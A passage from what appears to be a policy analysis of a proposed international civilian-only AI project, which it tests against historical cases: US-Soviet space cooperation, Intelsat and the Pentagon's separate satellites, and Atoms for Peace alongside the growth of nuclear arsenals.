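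Reviewing every result would severely limit how much the models could be used. If a reviewer needed ten minutes for each result, a staff of 1,000 working eight-hour days could clear 48,000 results a day. The accounts that Anthropic complained about were alone getting 640,000 answers a day. A project run this way could help to design medicines or fusion reactors, but it could not offer an assistant to every doctor and teacher, and the members' governments might reasonably question whether it was worth funding.

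In the worked example with two states, cooperation held when a unit of effort yielded more in the project than in arms. If tight security cut the project's yield from 0.6 to 0.3, a military return of 0.4, previously too low to make a member defect, would be enough. So the rules that best protect the civilian-only clause could also give members more reason to want their own programs.

The project could compromise by keeping each new model in its facilities at first, then offering hosted access, and finally releasing the weights. The clause would then delay military use without preventing it. The delay might be short, because outsiders would be catching up. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's open model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Hegseth wants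 new models within 30 days, so he would probably consider even a five-month delay a serious loss. If every member's army waited equally long, none would fall behind the others, but a member that secretly took the model on the first day would have a head start of several months.

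## Historical case: civilian space cooperation and military space programs

Rockets and satellites are dual-use in much the same way as frontier AI models. A rocket that can put a weather satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead, and a satellite that photographs crops can also photograph missile silos. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated in space on and off for three decades of the Cold War while each ran a large military space program.

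| Years | Joint civilian work | Military programs |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–61 | Almost none after Sputnik, the first satellite | First American spy-satellite photographs (1960) |
| 1962–64 | Agreement on weather data and other science (1962); Kennedy's offer of a joint Moon mission (1963) | First Soviet spy satellites; American nuclear anti-satellite missiles on Pacific islands |
| 1965–71 | Little beyond exchanges of data, then talks on docking | First Soviet tests of an anti-satellite weapon (1968) |
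| 1972–75 | Broader agreement (May 1972); Apollo-Soyuz flight (July 1975) | Soviet Almaz military stations, one with a gun |
| 1976–81 | Agreement renewed for five years (1977) | New Soviet anti-satellite tests (1976); American order for a new anti-satellite weapon (1977) |
| 1982–86 | Agreement lapses (1982), though joint work on rescue satellites continues | Strategic Defense Initiative (1983); American anti-satellite test (1985) |
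| 1987–91 | New agreement (April 1987) | Soviet prototype of a laser station fails to reach orbit (May 1987) |

Early US-Soviet space cooperation was modest. President Kennedy proposed a joint Moon mission at the United Nations in September 1963, but Soviet leaders had not accepted it when he died that November. Congress then barred NASA, the American civilian space agency, from spending money on a joint landing without congressional consent.

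Apollo-Soyuz was more ambitious. An American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit for about two days, using a mechanism that engineers from both countries had spent three years designing together. The crews trained in each other's countries, and the American astronauts saw the Soviet launch site at Baikonur.

The Americans working on Apollo-Soyuz did not see Almaz, a series of military space stations from which Soviet crews photographed targets on the ground. The Soviet Union flew these stations under the name Salyut, which it also used for its civilian stations. One of them carried an aircraft cannon for use against American spacecraft, and ground controllers fired it remotely in January 1975, six months before the joint flight. The gun stayed secret until after the Cold War. Apollo-Soyuz taught each side a lot about the other's part in the mission, but apparently little about the other's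 military space programs.

Civilian and military engineers also borrowed from each other. The first Salyut stations used hulls from the military Almaz program. The US Air Force planned a spy station, the Manned Orbiting Laboratory, whose two-man crew would have reached orbit in a modified NASA Gemini capsule. According to Spires's *Beyond Horizons*, a history of the Air Force in space, the station's telescope would have shown details six to nine inches across. The United States cancelled the program in 1969, before any crew had flown.

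### Did military spending follow cooperation?

NASA's *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President* lists American space budgets for every year from 1959 to 1998. A companion NASA table, *Space Activities of the U.S. Government*, adjusts them for inflation. The figures below are in billions of 1998 dollars, and the last column is the Pentagon's share of all federal space funding.

| Fiscal year | NASA | Defense Department | Defense share |
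|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 62% |
| 1962 (first agreement) | 8.4 | 6.0 | 39% |
| 1965 | 23.0 | 7.1 | 23% |
| 1969 (first Moon landing) | 15.4 | 8.1 | 34% |
| 1972 (second agreement) | 10.7 | 4.9 | 31% |
| 1976 (Apollo-Soyuz) | 8.7 | 5.3 | 37% |
| 1982 (agreement lapses) | 9.3 | 11.2 | 53% |
| 1988 (year after renewal) | 11.0 | 23.4 | 66% |
| 1991 | 15.4 | 16.7 | 51% |

NASA's budget tracked the race to the Moon, peaking several years before the landing and then falling by more than 60%. Cooperation with the Soviet Union had no visible effect on it.

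The Defense Department's space budget fell by 40% between 1969 and 1972, but nearly all of that fall came before the second agreement. The budget then rose by 9% over the four years to fiscal 1976, which began two weeks before Apollo-Soyuz flew. By 1982 the budget had more than doubled, although the agreement had been in force the whole time.

A defender of cooperation could group the same numbers differently, and they would fit the view that cooperation calmed the race. Defense funding grew by about 9% a year from 1972 to 1982, while the agreement was in force. It grew by about 15% a year in the five years after the agreement lapsed, then shrank by about 7% a year from 1987 to 1991, after the two countries signed a new one.

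But the first of those periods combines two, with growth of about 2% a year up to 1976 and 13% a year afterwards, and the agreement did not change in 1976. Political relations could also explain both the agreements and the budgets. President Reagan let the agreement lapse as part of his response to martial law in Poland, and the dispute over Poland also made military spending more popular. Budgets fell after 1988 as the Cold War was ending.

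There is no comparable Soviet budget. Even the American figures may be incomplete, because the office that ran the country's spy satellites was secret until 1992.

Launch counts are not a much better measure. Pentagon publications in the 1980s classed at least 70% of Soviet launches as military, but the Soviet Union gave most of its satellites the neutral name Kosmos, so outsiders had to guess what each one was for. The Pentagon also had an interest in reporting a high number. Even accurate counts are a poor measure of effort. The United States made more than 70 successful launches in 1966 and fewer than 20 in 1980, yet the Pentagon's space budget, adjusted for inflation, was slightly higher in 1980. American satellites had become heavier and lasted much longer.

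The motive for military space programs may have been steadier than their funding. An official history from the Office of Air Force History describes the service's rationale for its space activities as "remarkably constant" through the first decade of the space age. Armed services tend to describe themselves as consistent, but the history covers the years of the 1962 agreement and Kennedy's offer, and it would be odd for it to omit a change in rationale.

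### Anti-satellite weapons before and after Apollo-Soyuz

The Soviet anti-satellite weapon was a spacecraft that flew close to its target and exploded. The Soviet Union tested it from 1968 to 1971 and then stopped for about four years, a period that includes both the 1972 agreement and Apollo-Soyuz.

This pause is probably the best evidence that cooperation, or the thaw in relations around it, held back a weapon. However, the Soviet military declared the system operational in 1973, so the military may have had less need for tests. The tests resumed in February 1976, seven months after the joint flight.

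The United States had retired its nuclear anti-satellite missiles in 1975. They had serious practical problems, such as the damage a nuclear explosion in orbit would do to American satellites. After the Soviet tests resumed, President Ford ordered a new non-nuclear weapon on 18 January 1977, two days before he left office. President Carter continued the program while he sought a ban, and in September 1985 the United States destroyed one of its own satellites in a test, using a missile launched from a fighter plane.

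Some of the clearest military restraint came while the cooperation agreement was suspended. In March 1983 Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative, a program of defenses, some in orbit, against nuclear missiles. That August the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, declared a halt to Soviet anti-satellite tests, partly to build opposition to Reagan's plans. Congress barred American anti-satellite tests against objects in space starting at the end of 1985. The Soviet Union had tested during years of cooperation and stopped after the agreement was suspended, which suggests that joint flights did little to restrain testing.

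This one case cannot show how much larger, if at all, the US and Soviet military space programs would have been without cooperation, because there is no Cold War without Apollo-Soyuz to compare it with. It can refute the stronger claim that rivals who work together on a dual-use technology will lose interest in military advantage from it, since the two superpowers worked together and still wanted that advantage.

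This case is also a weak test of the joint AI project that supporters propose. Apollo-Soyuz cost the United States about $250 million, or roughly 3% of NASA's space budget over the three years before the flight. The two countries shared a docking mechanism but kept their own rockets, satellites and budgets. A large, exclusive project might have had more effect on their military space programs than this small, non-exclusive one, but rivals have never tried one in space.

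### Intelsat and the Pentagon's own satellites

Allies pooled much more than the superpowers did. In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat to own and run a global system of communications satellites. Intelsat is the model for Forethought's AI proposal. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, and Forethought notes that the rules kept its share from falling below 50.5%. Comsat, a company Congress created for the purpose, managed the system. Intelsat had its first satellite in orbit in 1965 and worldwide coverage by 1969.

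The Pentagon nearly shared Comsat's civilian satellite system. American forces had wanted communications satellites since the 1950s. Their first big project, Advent, became too heavy and expensive, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara cancelled it in 1962. The Air Force then planned a simpler system, and a company won the contract to build it, but in October 1963 McNamara paused the work to see whether renting capacity from Comsat would be cheaper.

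The resulting plan called for satellites that would serve telephone customers and reserve about half their capacity for the American government. In March 1964 officials from Comsat and the Pentagon toured London, Paris, Bonn and Rome to explain it. Abram Chayes recorded the response in his *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State*. A British official told the Americans that the European governments had briefly discussed the idea and found it a "political non-starter". Sweden and Austria, both neutral, reportedly said they could not take part in a system half reserved for the American military.

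Chayes thought the deal could survive if the government kept several options open, including having Comsat deploy a separate set of satellites for it. He pointed out that the Pentagon had its own reasons not to irritate the Europeans, and admitted he did not know what McNamara thought.

Opposition then grew in Washington, as recorded in the State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, a volume of official documents from the Johnson years. In May, Chet Holifield, who chaired the House subcommittee on military operations, wrote to President Johnson urging the government to build its own system immediately. He warned that if Comsat's foreign partners objected to the military connection, the State Department would refuse to approve it and the Pentagon would have lost a year or more. His subcommittee was holding long hearings on the subject, and the second volume of the House Committee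 on Government Operations' *Satellite communications, 1964* (1964) focuses on how the agreement with the Europeans would affect military use of Comsat.

General James O'Connell, President Johnson's telecommunications adviser, wrote that America's promotion of a peaceful global system "appears hypocritical" if its military could use half of it. He feared that this could drive other countries out. Donald Hornig, Johnson's science adviser, also thought that separating the two systems would be better for foreign relations.

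McNamara ended the talks with Comsat on 15 July 1964. In August, less than two weeks before the Intelsat agreements opened for signature, Johnson announced that the Pentagon would have its own satellites.

#### Was foreign participation a reason?

Histories differ on why the Pentagon and Comsat did not share a satellite system, and on how much each reason mattered. Spires gives three reasons: they could not agree on the price, they could not agree on whether the satellites needed separate military repeaters (the equipment that receives a signal and sends it back to Earth), and putting military functions on a civilian system meant for other countries "created international concerns". The Space Review's *When second best is good enough* instead says that commercial companies could not meet many military requirements, especially for secure communications.

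Secrecy alone probably did not end the talks in July. On 10 June, five weeks before they ended, the deputy defense secretary, Cyrus Vance, and another senior official were still telling the White House that the shared design met all the important technical and operational requirements. They wanted the deal, so they may have exaggerated, but Vance was the Pentagon's second most senior official and was still willing to make this claim.

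Foreign partners made a shared system harder to arrange, because several of them did not want to help run an American military network and the American military did not want to rely on them. A 1965 House report, reprinted in part in LaVean's *An Analysis of the Feasibility of Increased Dependence on Commercial Communications Satellites* (1975), lists six distinctive military requirements. The first is that the system must be under military control at all times "without dependence on foreign companies or governments". Others include resistance to jamming and physical attack, and small ground stations that troops can move to remote places. No owner of a telephone system for large cities would have a reason to pay for these features.

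The Pentagon also wanted its own satellites before Intelsat existed, so Intelsat did not create that demand. The 1962 law that led to Comsat explicitly allowed a separate system for "unique governmental needs", and McNamara told the Senate that year that he would build one for the military's special traffic and send everything else over commercial satellites. For about nine months, he considered meeting the military demand through the civilian system, but he decided against it, partly because that system was international.

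This suggests an uncomfortable trade-off for a joint AI project. Having a separate military program helped make the civilian project acceptable to neutral countries. If the Pentagon had kept its half of the satellites, Intelsat might have had fewer members, and the American military would still have used satellites for war.

#### Two systems in practice

The military satellites were cheap and rather crude. Seven went up in June 1966, and 26 had reached orbit by June 1968. They had no batteries and could not receive commands from the ground, so the Soviet Union could not interfere with them that way either. By 1967 they linked commanders in Vietnam with Washington, and a secret project used them to send reconnaissance photographs from Saigon for analysis.

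The Space Review puts the cost of the revised system at $33 million, about 2% of what the Pentagon received for space in 1965 alone. At that price, duplicating a civilian project was an easy decision. A separate frontier AI program would be far more expensive, and some governments might decide they could not afford both it and a civilian joint project. The largest military powers probably could, judging by the Pentagon's budget request for AI computing.

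The split was never complete. Under Intelsat's permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, members could use its satellites for specialized services "other than for military purposes", but the exclusion did not cover ordinary telephone and data circuits. LaVean, an engineer at the Pentagon's communications agency, counted nearly 200 long-distance satellite links that the Pentagon was leasing from commercial companies by 1975. He thought that using commercial satellites more, in the right places, could save over $100 million a year compared with the existing ground network. The armed forces used the civilian systems for administration and supplies, and their own satellites for anything sensitive. The members of a joint AI project might well divide their work the same way.

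The United States also tried to limit how many military satellite systems its allies built. *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338 (Revised)* (Rostow, 1967) set out a White House policy of encouraging selected allies to use American military satellites, at their own expense, rather than develop their own. Under the policy, the United States could refuse to sell satellite technology to countries that planned to use it against this policy or against Intelsat's position as the single global commercial system. Britain and NATO soon had their own military satellites anyway, based on the American design and launched by American rockets.

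The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat. The United States officially welcomed Soviet participation because it wanted one system for the whole world, but Chayes recommended waiting until June 1964 to hold talks, when "the risks of Soviet participation would be minimal" because the terms with the Europeans would be nearly settled. At the talks in Geneva, the Soviet delegation complained that allocating votes by telephone traffic gave the United States a majority. The American side replied that the country that had pioneered the technology would inevitably have the most influence in the early years. In 1971 the Soviet Union set up a rival organization, Intersputnik, which remained small.

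### What did hold back weapons in space

Some restraint in space was real and lasted a long time, but most of it came from treaties about weapons and from self-interest.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans states from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit, and no state is known to have done so. It does not ban conventional weapons in orbit, such as the gun on a Soviet Almaz station, or missiles launched from the ground at satellites. Its full peaceful-use clause applies only to the Moon and other celestial bodies, where militaries had no reason to operate.

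States gave up little even by banning bombs in orbit. A bomb in orbit is harder to control than a missile in a silo, and it passes over its target only at certain times. In the terms of the earlier worked example, its military return was low, so states had little temptation to break the ban. The Soviet Union still got around the spirit of the ban by developing a missile that could send a warhead into orbit and bring it down before it completed a full circuit. The American government chose not to call this a violation.

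In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defenses and an interim agreement on nuclear missiles. Both barred each side from interfering with the other's "national technical means of verification", which in practice mostly meant spy satellites. Both states needed the satellites to count missiles, and an attack on one would have endangered the agreements. But the rule allowed each state to build anti-satellite weapons and test them on its own targets, and both did. Talks in 1978 and 1979 on banning such weapons ended without an agreement.

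Nixon signed the treaty limiting missile defenses two days after the space cooperation agreement, at the same Moscow summit. Any calming effect that Apollo-Soyuz had on the military competition in the early 1970s is probably impossible to separate from the effect of the arms treaties. The treaties had a much more obvious way to calm that competition, because they dealt with weapons directly.

Each side also had its own satellites to lose. In July 1962 the United States exploded a nuclear weapon high above the Pacific, and the radiation damaged several satellites, including American ones. The next year the two superpowers and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests in space. Neither superpower ever destroyed any of the other's satellites. Both relied on satellites to warn them of a nuclear attack, so destroying one could easily have looked like the start of a war.

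American policy on the peaceful use of space had some effect on weapons, partly by moving them from orbit to the ground. Spires describes how McNamara cancelled a plan for missile defenses in orbit in 1963 and reduced a satellite inspector program, which might have led to an orbiting anti-satellite weapon, to a study. He turned to ground-based systems, which he considered cheaper and more reliable and which fitted the policy better. The United States then based its anti-satellite missiles on Pacific islands. This made space a little more peaceful, but satellites passing over those islands were hardly safer.

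An AI agreement could copy the most useful of these rules by banning interference with the equipment that monitors data centers. States could do this without building models together.

### The International Space Station

The best argument for Apollo-Soyuz is that it helped later cooperation. In 1993 the United States and Russia decided to merge their space station plans, and the first part of the International Space Station reached orbit in 1998. The docking mechanism that joined American shuttles to Russia's Mir station, and later to the International Space Station, was derived from the Apollo-Soyuz design. Thomas Stafford, who had commanded the Apollo crew, led a review of the joint program's safety and readiness with Russian counterparts in the 1990s. The contacts and engineering from Apollo-Soyuz thus lasted two decades, including five years when no general agreement was in force.

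They were useful once the two governments wanted to cooperate. The governments wanted to because the Soviet Union had collapsed, Russia needed money, and Washington hoped to keep Russian rocket engineers from selling their skills elsewhere. Without Apollo-Soyuz, the two countries might still have built a joint station, but later or with more accidents.

The 1998 agreement on the International Space Station limits the station to peaceful purposes, but it lets the partner that provides a module decide whether a planned use of that module is peaceful. In the 1980s, when the only planned partners were US allies, the Pentagon had insisted that the United States be free to use its part of the station for national security. A similar rule would make an AI project much easier to join, but it would also let each member decide for itself whether, for example, searching a rival's software for flaws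 was peaceful.

Cooperation on the station has continued through wars and sanctions that ended much other cooperation between Russia and the West, but Russia has also continued to build anti-satellite weapons. On 15 November 2021 it destroyed one of its own old satellites with a missile, creating more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. The seven people aboard the station, two of them Russian, had to shelter in their return spacecraft. Eight months later, while Russia was at war in Ukraine, NASA and the Russian space agency signed an agreement to keep flying crew members on each other's spacecraft.

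## Historical case: Atoms for Peace and the growth of nuclear arsenals

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to hand the most dangerous parts of nuclear technology to a single international owner. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the offer to the United Nations, and it became known as the Baruch Plan. It is the closest historical parallel to an exclusive AI project, because it would have banned dangerous nuclear work anywhere else. Seven years later President Eisenhower made a much looser offer, Atoms for Peace, under which states would keep their own nuclear programs and contribute some of their bomb material to a shared bank for civilian use.

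### The Baruch Plan

Baruch started from a report that Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had issued that March, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as a key author. Their problem was that a reactor splits uranium atoms to make heat, which can generate electricity, but also turns some of the remaining uranium into plutonium, which can go into a bomb. The report argued that if countries ran their own reactors and only promised not to misuse the plutonium, no inspection system could give "any reasonable security against diversion" (quoted in Sokolski, *Early International Nuclear Controls*).

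The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an international authority own and run the uranium mines, the plants that made bomb material, and research into how bombs work. Countries could keep safer facilities, such as small research reactors. An inspector who found a national plutonium plant would not have to work out its purpose, because the plant would be illegal. The authority would also spread its plants around the world. A government could still seize the ones on its territory, but other countries would notice, and the report estimated that the government would need at least a year to make enough bombs to influence a war.

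Baruch added punishments for violators, which a majority of the Security Council could impose and the Soviet Union could not veto. He also required the Soviet Union to accept inspection before the United States gave up its bombs. The Soviet government wanted to ban the weapons first and set up controls later. Each side wanted the other to take the risk of going first. The Soviet Union was already working on its own bomb, and its first test, in August 1949, ended any real chance for the plan.

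The United States limited its nuclear production at first and had only 13 bombs by 1947, but by 1949 it had 170. The early limit may have been partly restraint for the sake of the talks, though the wartime laboratories had also lost many of their staff.

### Eisenhower's bank

By 1953 both the United States and the Soviet Union had the bomb, and American planners worried that the Soviets would soon have enough for a crippling attack. A 1950 strategy paper had estimated that 200 bombs would be enough, since about half would reach their targets and destroy 100 cities. It expected the Soviet Union to have that many by mid-1954. *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021), a set of lecture notes, traces Eisenhower's proposal to this fear of a "knockout blow".

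In September Eisenhower asked his advisers to suppose that each side gave the United Nations "X kilograms of fissionable material", meaning plutonium or uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. Lewis Strauss chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, which made America's bombs. He saw little point in the idea at first because both countries would still have large amounts of material in weapons, as Hewlett and Holl explain in *A History of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, the agency's official history.

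Strauss then drew up a much stricter version. All uranium mines would close for ten years. Each country would shut down its plutonium reactors except for one, which would make isotopes for research. Every month each nuclear power would deliver a fixed amount of material to a world authority. The authority might store it in underground tanks on Ascension Island, in the South Atlantic, in a solution so dilute that a thief would need a supertanker full of it to make one bomb.

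Eisenhower kept the deposits and dropped the closures. The proposal he presented to the United Nations on 8 December 1953 had four steps, which the State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations* (1956) sets out:

1. The United States, the Soviet Union and other governments would start paying uranium and fissile material into an international agency. They would settle the amounts in private talks.
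2. The agency would store the material and protect it from seizure.
3. Its experts would find ways to use the material in farming, medicine and especially electricity for countries that were short of power.
4. As the payments continued, they would begin to reduce the destructive power of the world's atomic stockpiles.

The proposal could begin without inspectors, which was its great practical advantage. The agency could weigh the material a country delivered without learning anything about its bombers, factories or remaining bombs. This avoided the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, in which inspections reveal too much. Eisenhower and his staff called the idea "Baruch by the backdoor".

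But the agency cannot tell from weighing the deliveries how much material a country has kept or how much more it is making. Suppose a government has 1,000 kg of bomb material, makes another 500 kg over a year and contributes 100 kg to the bank. It ends the year with 1,400 kg. Its stock shrinks only if it contributes more than it makes, and Eisenhower's proposal put no limit on how much it could make.

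His officials understood this. Three weeks after the speech, Bowie, the State Department's head of policy planning, wrote in a memo titled *Atomic Control Plan* (1953) that the pool "need not affect in any way the production of atomic materials". He thought the pool might take "only a very small part" of what countries made and held.

### Why the United States could pay more

Eisenhower recorded his reasons in his diary two days after the speech (*Excerpt from the diary of Dwight D. Eisenhower*, 1953). He thought the United States could give up two or three times as much material as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position.

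The stockpile figures support him. In 1953 the United States had 1,169 warheads and the Soviet Union perhaps 120, a ratio of about 10 to 1. If the Soviet Union had contributed enough material for 60 warheads and the United States three times as much, the United States would have had 989 warheads left and the Soviet Union 60, a ratio of more than 16 to 1. The Soviet Union would also have been further from the 200 bombs that American planners feared.

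Eisenhower's offer was therefore less generous than it sounded, because he could contribute more than his rival and still gain an advantage. That gave Soviet leaders good reason to refuse. If each side had contributed the same share of its stock, the ratio between their stocks would have stayed at 10 to 1. Brundage's plan for rivals to contribute matching shares of their computing power is fairer in this respect, although the weaker side would still be agreeing to stay behind.

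Strauss had insisted that any proposal benefit the United States even if the Soviet Union rejected it. Atoms for Peace met this condition because a Soviet refusal would look bad to poorer countries that wanted nuclear power.

### The Soviet reply

The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, gave the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, a full reply in Geneva on 27 April 1954. Before any talks on peaceful uses, Molotov wanted an unconditional promise not to use nuclear weapons. He argued that the contributions would be too small to reduce the material going into weapons, and that the publicity might distract the world from a ban.

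He also pointed out that power reactors make bomb material as a by-product, so spreading them would increase the world's supply of it. Eisenhower and Strauss had planned carefully for the safety of the material in the bank but had given no thought to the plutonium that would come out of the reactors. Britain's Calder Hall, which opened in 1956 as the first large nuclear power station, sold electricity to the public, but the government had built it mainly to make plutonium for bombs.

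According to Touran's *Notes on Atoms for Peace and War* (2019), the American government had considered similar dual-purpose reactors but dropped them because its military reactors were already making enough plutonium. So civilian reactors could help a state that was short of bomb material, but they added little for one with large military plants.

Dulles replied that engineers could find ways to prevent diversion. He rejected the ban because "a mere paper promise" might tempt an aggressor to attack in the hope that its victim would hesitate to use nuclear weapons. The underlying military reason was that the United States was counting on nuclear weapons to make up for the Soviet Union's larger army. Frank Nash, a senior Defense Department official, told colleagues that giving up only nuclear weapons would amount to "defense suicide".

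Each government proposed a deal that favored its own forces. The American proposal would have preserved the US lead in nuclear weapons, while the Soviet proposal would have made the USSR's advantage in troop numbers more valuable.

### How the bank became an agency

Dulles answered some of Molotov's objections by narrowing the plan's aims. In July 1954 the State Department told Moscow that the agency was not meant to control weapons, only to start cooperation on peaceful uses and improve the atmosphere for later talks. In September Dulles told the United Nations that the plan's first steps would not affect Soviet military capability. He probably meant to reassure Moscow, but he also gave up the part of Eisenhower's idea that might have reduced arsenals.

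American diplomats meanwhile began drafting the agency's rules with Britain, Canada and other friendly countries, mostly uranium producers. Their early draft made the agency more of a broker, arranging for one country to supply another, than a bank holding nuclear material itself. A later British draft did much the same. The version the diplomats circulated in August 1955 allowed the agency to do both.

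The Soviet government gradually became more cooperative. In November 1954 it stopped demanding a weapons pledge before talks on peaceful uses. In July 1955 it offered 50 kg of fissile material, though it wanted supplying countries to deal directly with buyers. By October it seemed willing to let the agency take custody of material and send inspectors, with respect for "sovereign rights". The State Department thought a meeting of experts in Geneva that August might have helped change Soviet minds, which is a point in favor of technical cooperation between rivals.

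The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil then joined the eight countries that had been writing the rules. In 1956 the American negotiator, James Wadsworth, proposed that countries receiving reactors through the agency should hand over their used fuel, including the plutonium in it. The agency would then have stored new bomb material, though not existing stocks. India, the Soviet Union and others objected, and Washington told Wadsworth to give way. Eisenhower did not want to lose the agency, and he thought economical nuclear power was at least a decade away, if it was possible at all. *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* gives most weight to a third reason, that his administration feared a Soviet stockpile large enough for a knockout blow more than a few bombs in the hands of new states.

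The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in July 1957. It could accept and distribute fissile material, but very little passed through it. Uranium was plentiful, and countries that wanted reactors could get fuel directly from a superpower. These direct deals let the supplier choose which countries to supply, which it could not do through a common bank. The United States had been planning such deals since soon after the speech. The Atomic Energy Commission's draft report *Research Reactors for Foreign Application* describes a program to help other countries build small reactors under bilateral agreements, using fuel that was not weapons-grade.

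The IAEA became best known for inspecting civilian plants, mostly in countries that had no nuclear weapons. Much of its work was therefore the kind of inspection that Eisenhower had hoped to postpone. The United States and the Soviet Union, whose stocks of fissile material the bank was supposed to reduce, had no duty to open their weapons plants.

### Did the arsenals slow down?

The American figures below come from yearly counts that the Defense Department declassified in 2010. Moscow has never published comparable counts, so the Soviet figures are rounded estimates by the researchers Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen.

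| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 (speech) | 1,169 | 120 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 150 |
| 1955 (Geneva conference) | 2,422 | 200 |
| 1956 | 3,692 | 430 |
| 1957 (IAEA begins) | 5,543 | 660 |
| 1958 | 7,345 | 870 |
| 1959 | 12,298 | 1,100 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 1,600 |
| 1961 | 22,229 | 2,500 |

Over these eight years the American arsenal grew 19-fold and the Soviet one about 21-fold. The Soviet Union passed the feared figure of 200 soon after 1955, perhaps a year or two later than the planners had expected. The bank held nothing, so it could not have caused the delay.

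The United States added about 250 warheads a year from 1949 to 1953, before the Atoms for Peace speech, and about 2,600 a year from 1953 to 1961. A defender of Atoms for Peace could point out that the arsenal's annual growth rate fell from about 62% to about 45% between these periods, but the same number of new warheads is a smaller percentage of a larger arsenal.

The warheads were also becoming more powerful. In March 1954, less than three months after the speech, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb with a force of 15 million tons of TNT, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

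The amounts that governments pledged to the agency were tiny by comparison. In October 1956 Eisenhower offered it 5,000 kg of uranium-235, the part of uranium that bomb makers need, and promised to match what other members gave until mid-1960. Inspectors today treat 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for a first bomb. On that measure:

- The Soviet offer of 50 kg was enough for 2 bombs, or about 1% of the Soviet arsenal in 1955. If the material had been plutonium, it would have been enough for 6.
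- The American offer was enough for 200 bombs. Between 1956 and 1957 the United States added 1,851 warheads, so it was adding 200 about every 40 days.

These figures are rough because real weapons vary widely in how much material they need. Strauss had warned Eisenhower that hydrogen bombs would need much less fissile material for the same explosive power, so the importance of a given deposit would depend on the weapon design. Even if the true number were several times higher, the American pledge would still have equaled a few months of arsenal growth.

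### Might growth have been faster without it?

Arsenals can grow quickly and still be smaller than they would otherwise have been. Atoms for Peace could have had this effect most simply by taking material away from weapons. Even if all 5,000 kg pledged had otherwise gone into warheads, the United States would have had perhaps 200 more in 1961, or about 1% of its arsenal. The 5,000 kg came out of 20,000 kg that Eisenhower had set aside for peaceful use in friendly countries. The full 20,000 kg would have been enough for about 800 warheads, less than 4% of the total, and other countries took only part of it in those years.

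The effect could have been larger if cooperation had eased leaders' fears and led them to order fewer weapons. This seems unlikely for the United States, at least in the 1950s, because President Truman had already ordered a huge expansion of the bomb plants. Much of it was under construction when officials briefed Eisenhower in November 1952. Their figures showed the Atomic Energy Commission's budget rising from $1.6 billion in 1952 to $4.1 billion in 1953. At the end of 1953, the agency expected its uranium supplies to more than double by 1955, according to its *Summary of Semiannual Status Report to the President*.

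Eisenhower also did not plan to cut the program in return for Soviet cooperation. In late December 1953, his adviser C. D. Jackson wrote to him about a meeting at which State and Defense Department officials had argued over the speech. Jackson had told them that the president had never intended "to interfere with the planned build-up", regardless of any talks with the Soviets. The letter is published as *The Special Assistant to the President (Jackson) to the President*.

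The same dates count against the opposite theory, that Atoms for Peace caused the buildup by making it respectable, because the government had approved and paid for most of the new plants before anyone thought of the speech. The speech may have made the buildup easier to defend later, especially to allies, but nobody can say how many warheads that added.

The Soviet side is harder to judge. Its leaders were far behind and trying to catch up, and a shared program that did not reduce the American lead gave them little reason to stop.

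A limit on production would have been a much better test of whether the two states wanted to slow down, and Eisenhower tried to get one. In 1956 he considered a plan to put all new fissile material to peaceful use under inspection. *We can't go on the way we are* (Burr, 2010), a collection of declassified documents, recounts that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Admiral Arthur Radford, objected that "we would have to revise all our war plans". Eisenhower overruled him and offered versions of the plan from 1957 onward. In 1960 he overruled his defense secretary, Thomas Gates, to offer it again.

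But he also expected the limit to leave the United States with a "very substantial nuclear capability", and the Soviet Union refused for that reason. Semyon Tsarapkin, a Soviet negotiator, asked why his country should accept when the Americans had been making the material for five years longer. Burr finds that American enthusiasm also rose and fell with the military's view of who was ahead. Each government wanted to stop the race at a moment that favored it, but no moment favored both, and the civilian agency they had founded together did not change this.

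### Sincere, propaganda or both?

Historians disagree about what Eisenhower was trying to do with Atoms for Peace. Thomas Soapes presented him as a cold warrior who sincerely wanted disarmament and was looking for a first step. Kenneth Osgood emphasizes the propaganda and argues that talk of peaceful atomic energy helped the public accept a growing arsenal.

The Eisenhower Library takes a kinder view, describing a president who felt "a moral imperative" to warn the world about the new weapons. The library is not a neutral judge of Eisenhower, but what he said in private partly supports its view. When officials told him about the first hydrogen bomb test, days after his election, he said there was no need to "build enough destructive power to destroy everything". The Eisenhower Foundation's *Eisenhower Questions Nuclear Disarmament and Orders Further Study of America's Atomic Strategy* covers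 a memo he sent to Jackson on 31 December 1953. In it, he wrote that America's nuclear lead should not by itself decide its policy, and he asked for a deeper study of disarmament.

The evidence that Atoms for Peace served as propaganda is also strong. Jackson, who managed the drafting of the speech, was Eisenhower's adviser on psychological warfare. His December letter came with a list of ways to win the argument with Moscow, such as planting favorable articles and finding a foreign diplomat to make the American case. A year later, the draft plan *Special Report to the OCB on Information Planning on Nuclear Energy Projects* (1955) recommended announcing peaceful projects around the time of weapons news "in order to reduce attention" to the weapons. The OCB, or Operations Coordinating Board, helped carry out national security policy across the government.

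Eisenhower was open about the nuclear buildup. In his Atoms for Peace speech, he told the United Nations that the American stockpile "increases daily". Three days earlier, in Bermuda, he had told Churchill that people increasingly saw nuclear weapons as part of conventional armament, according to the Eisenhower Foundation. He seems to have believed in both the peaceful program and the weapons program, and to have wanted the peaceful program to make the weapons program less dangerous.

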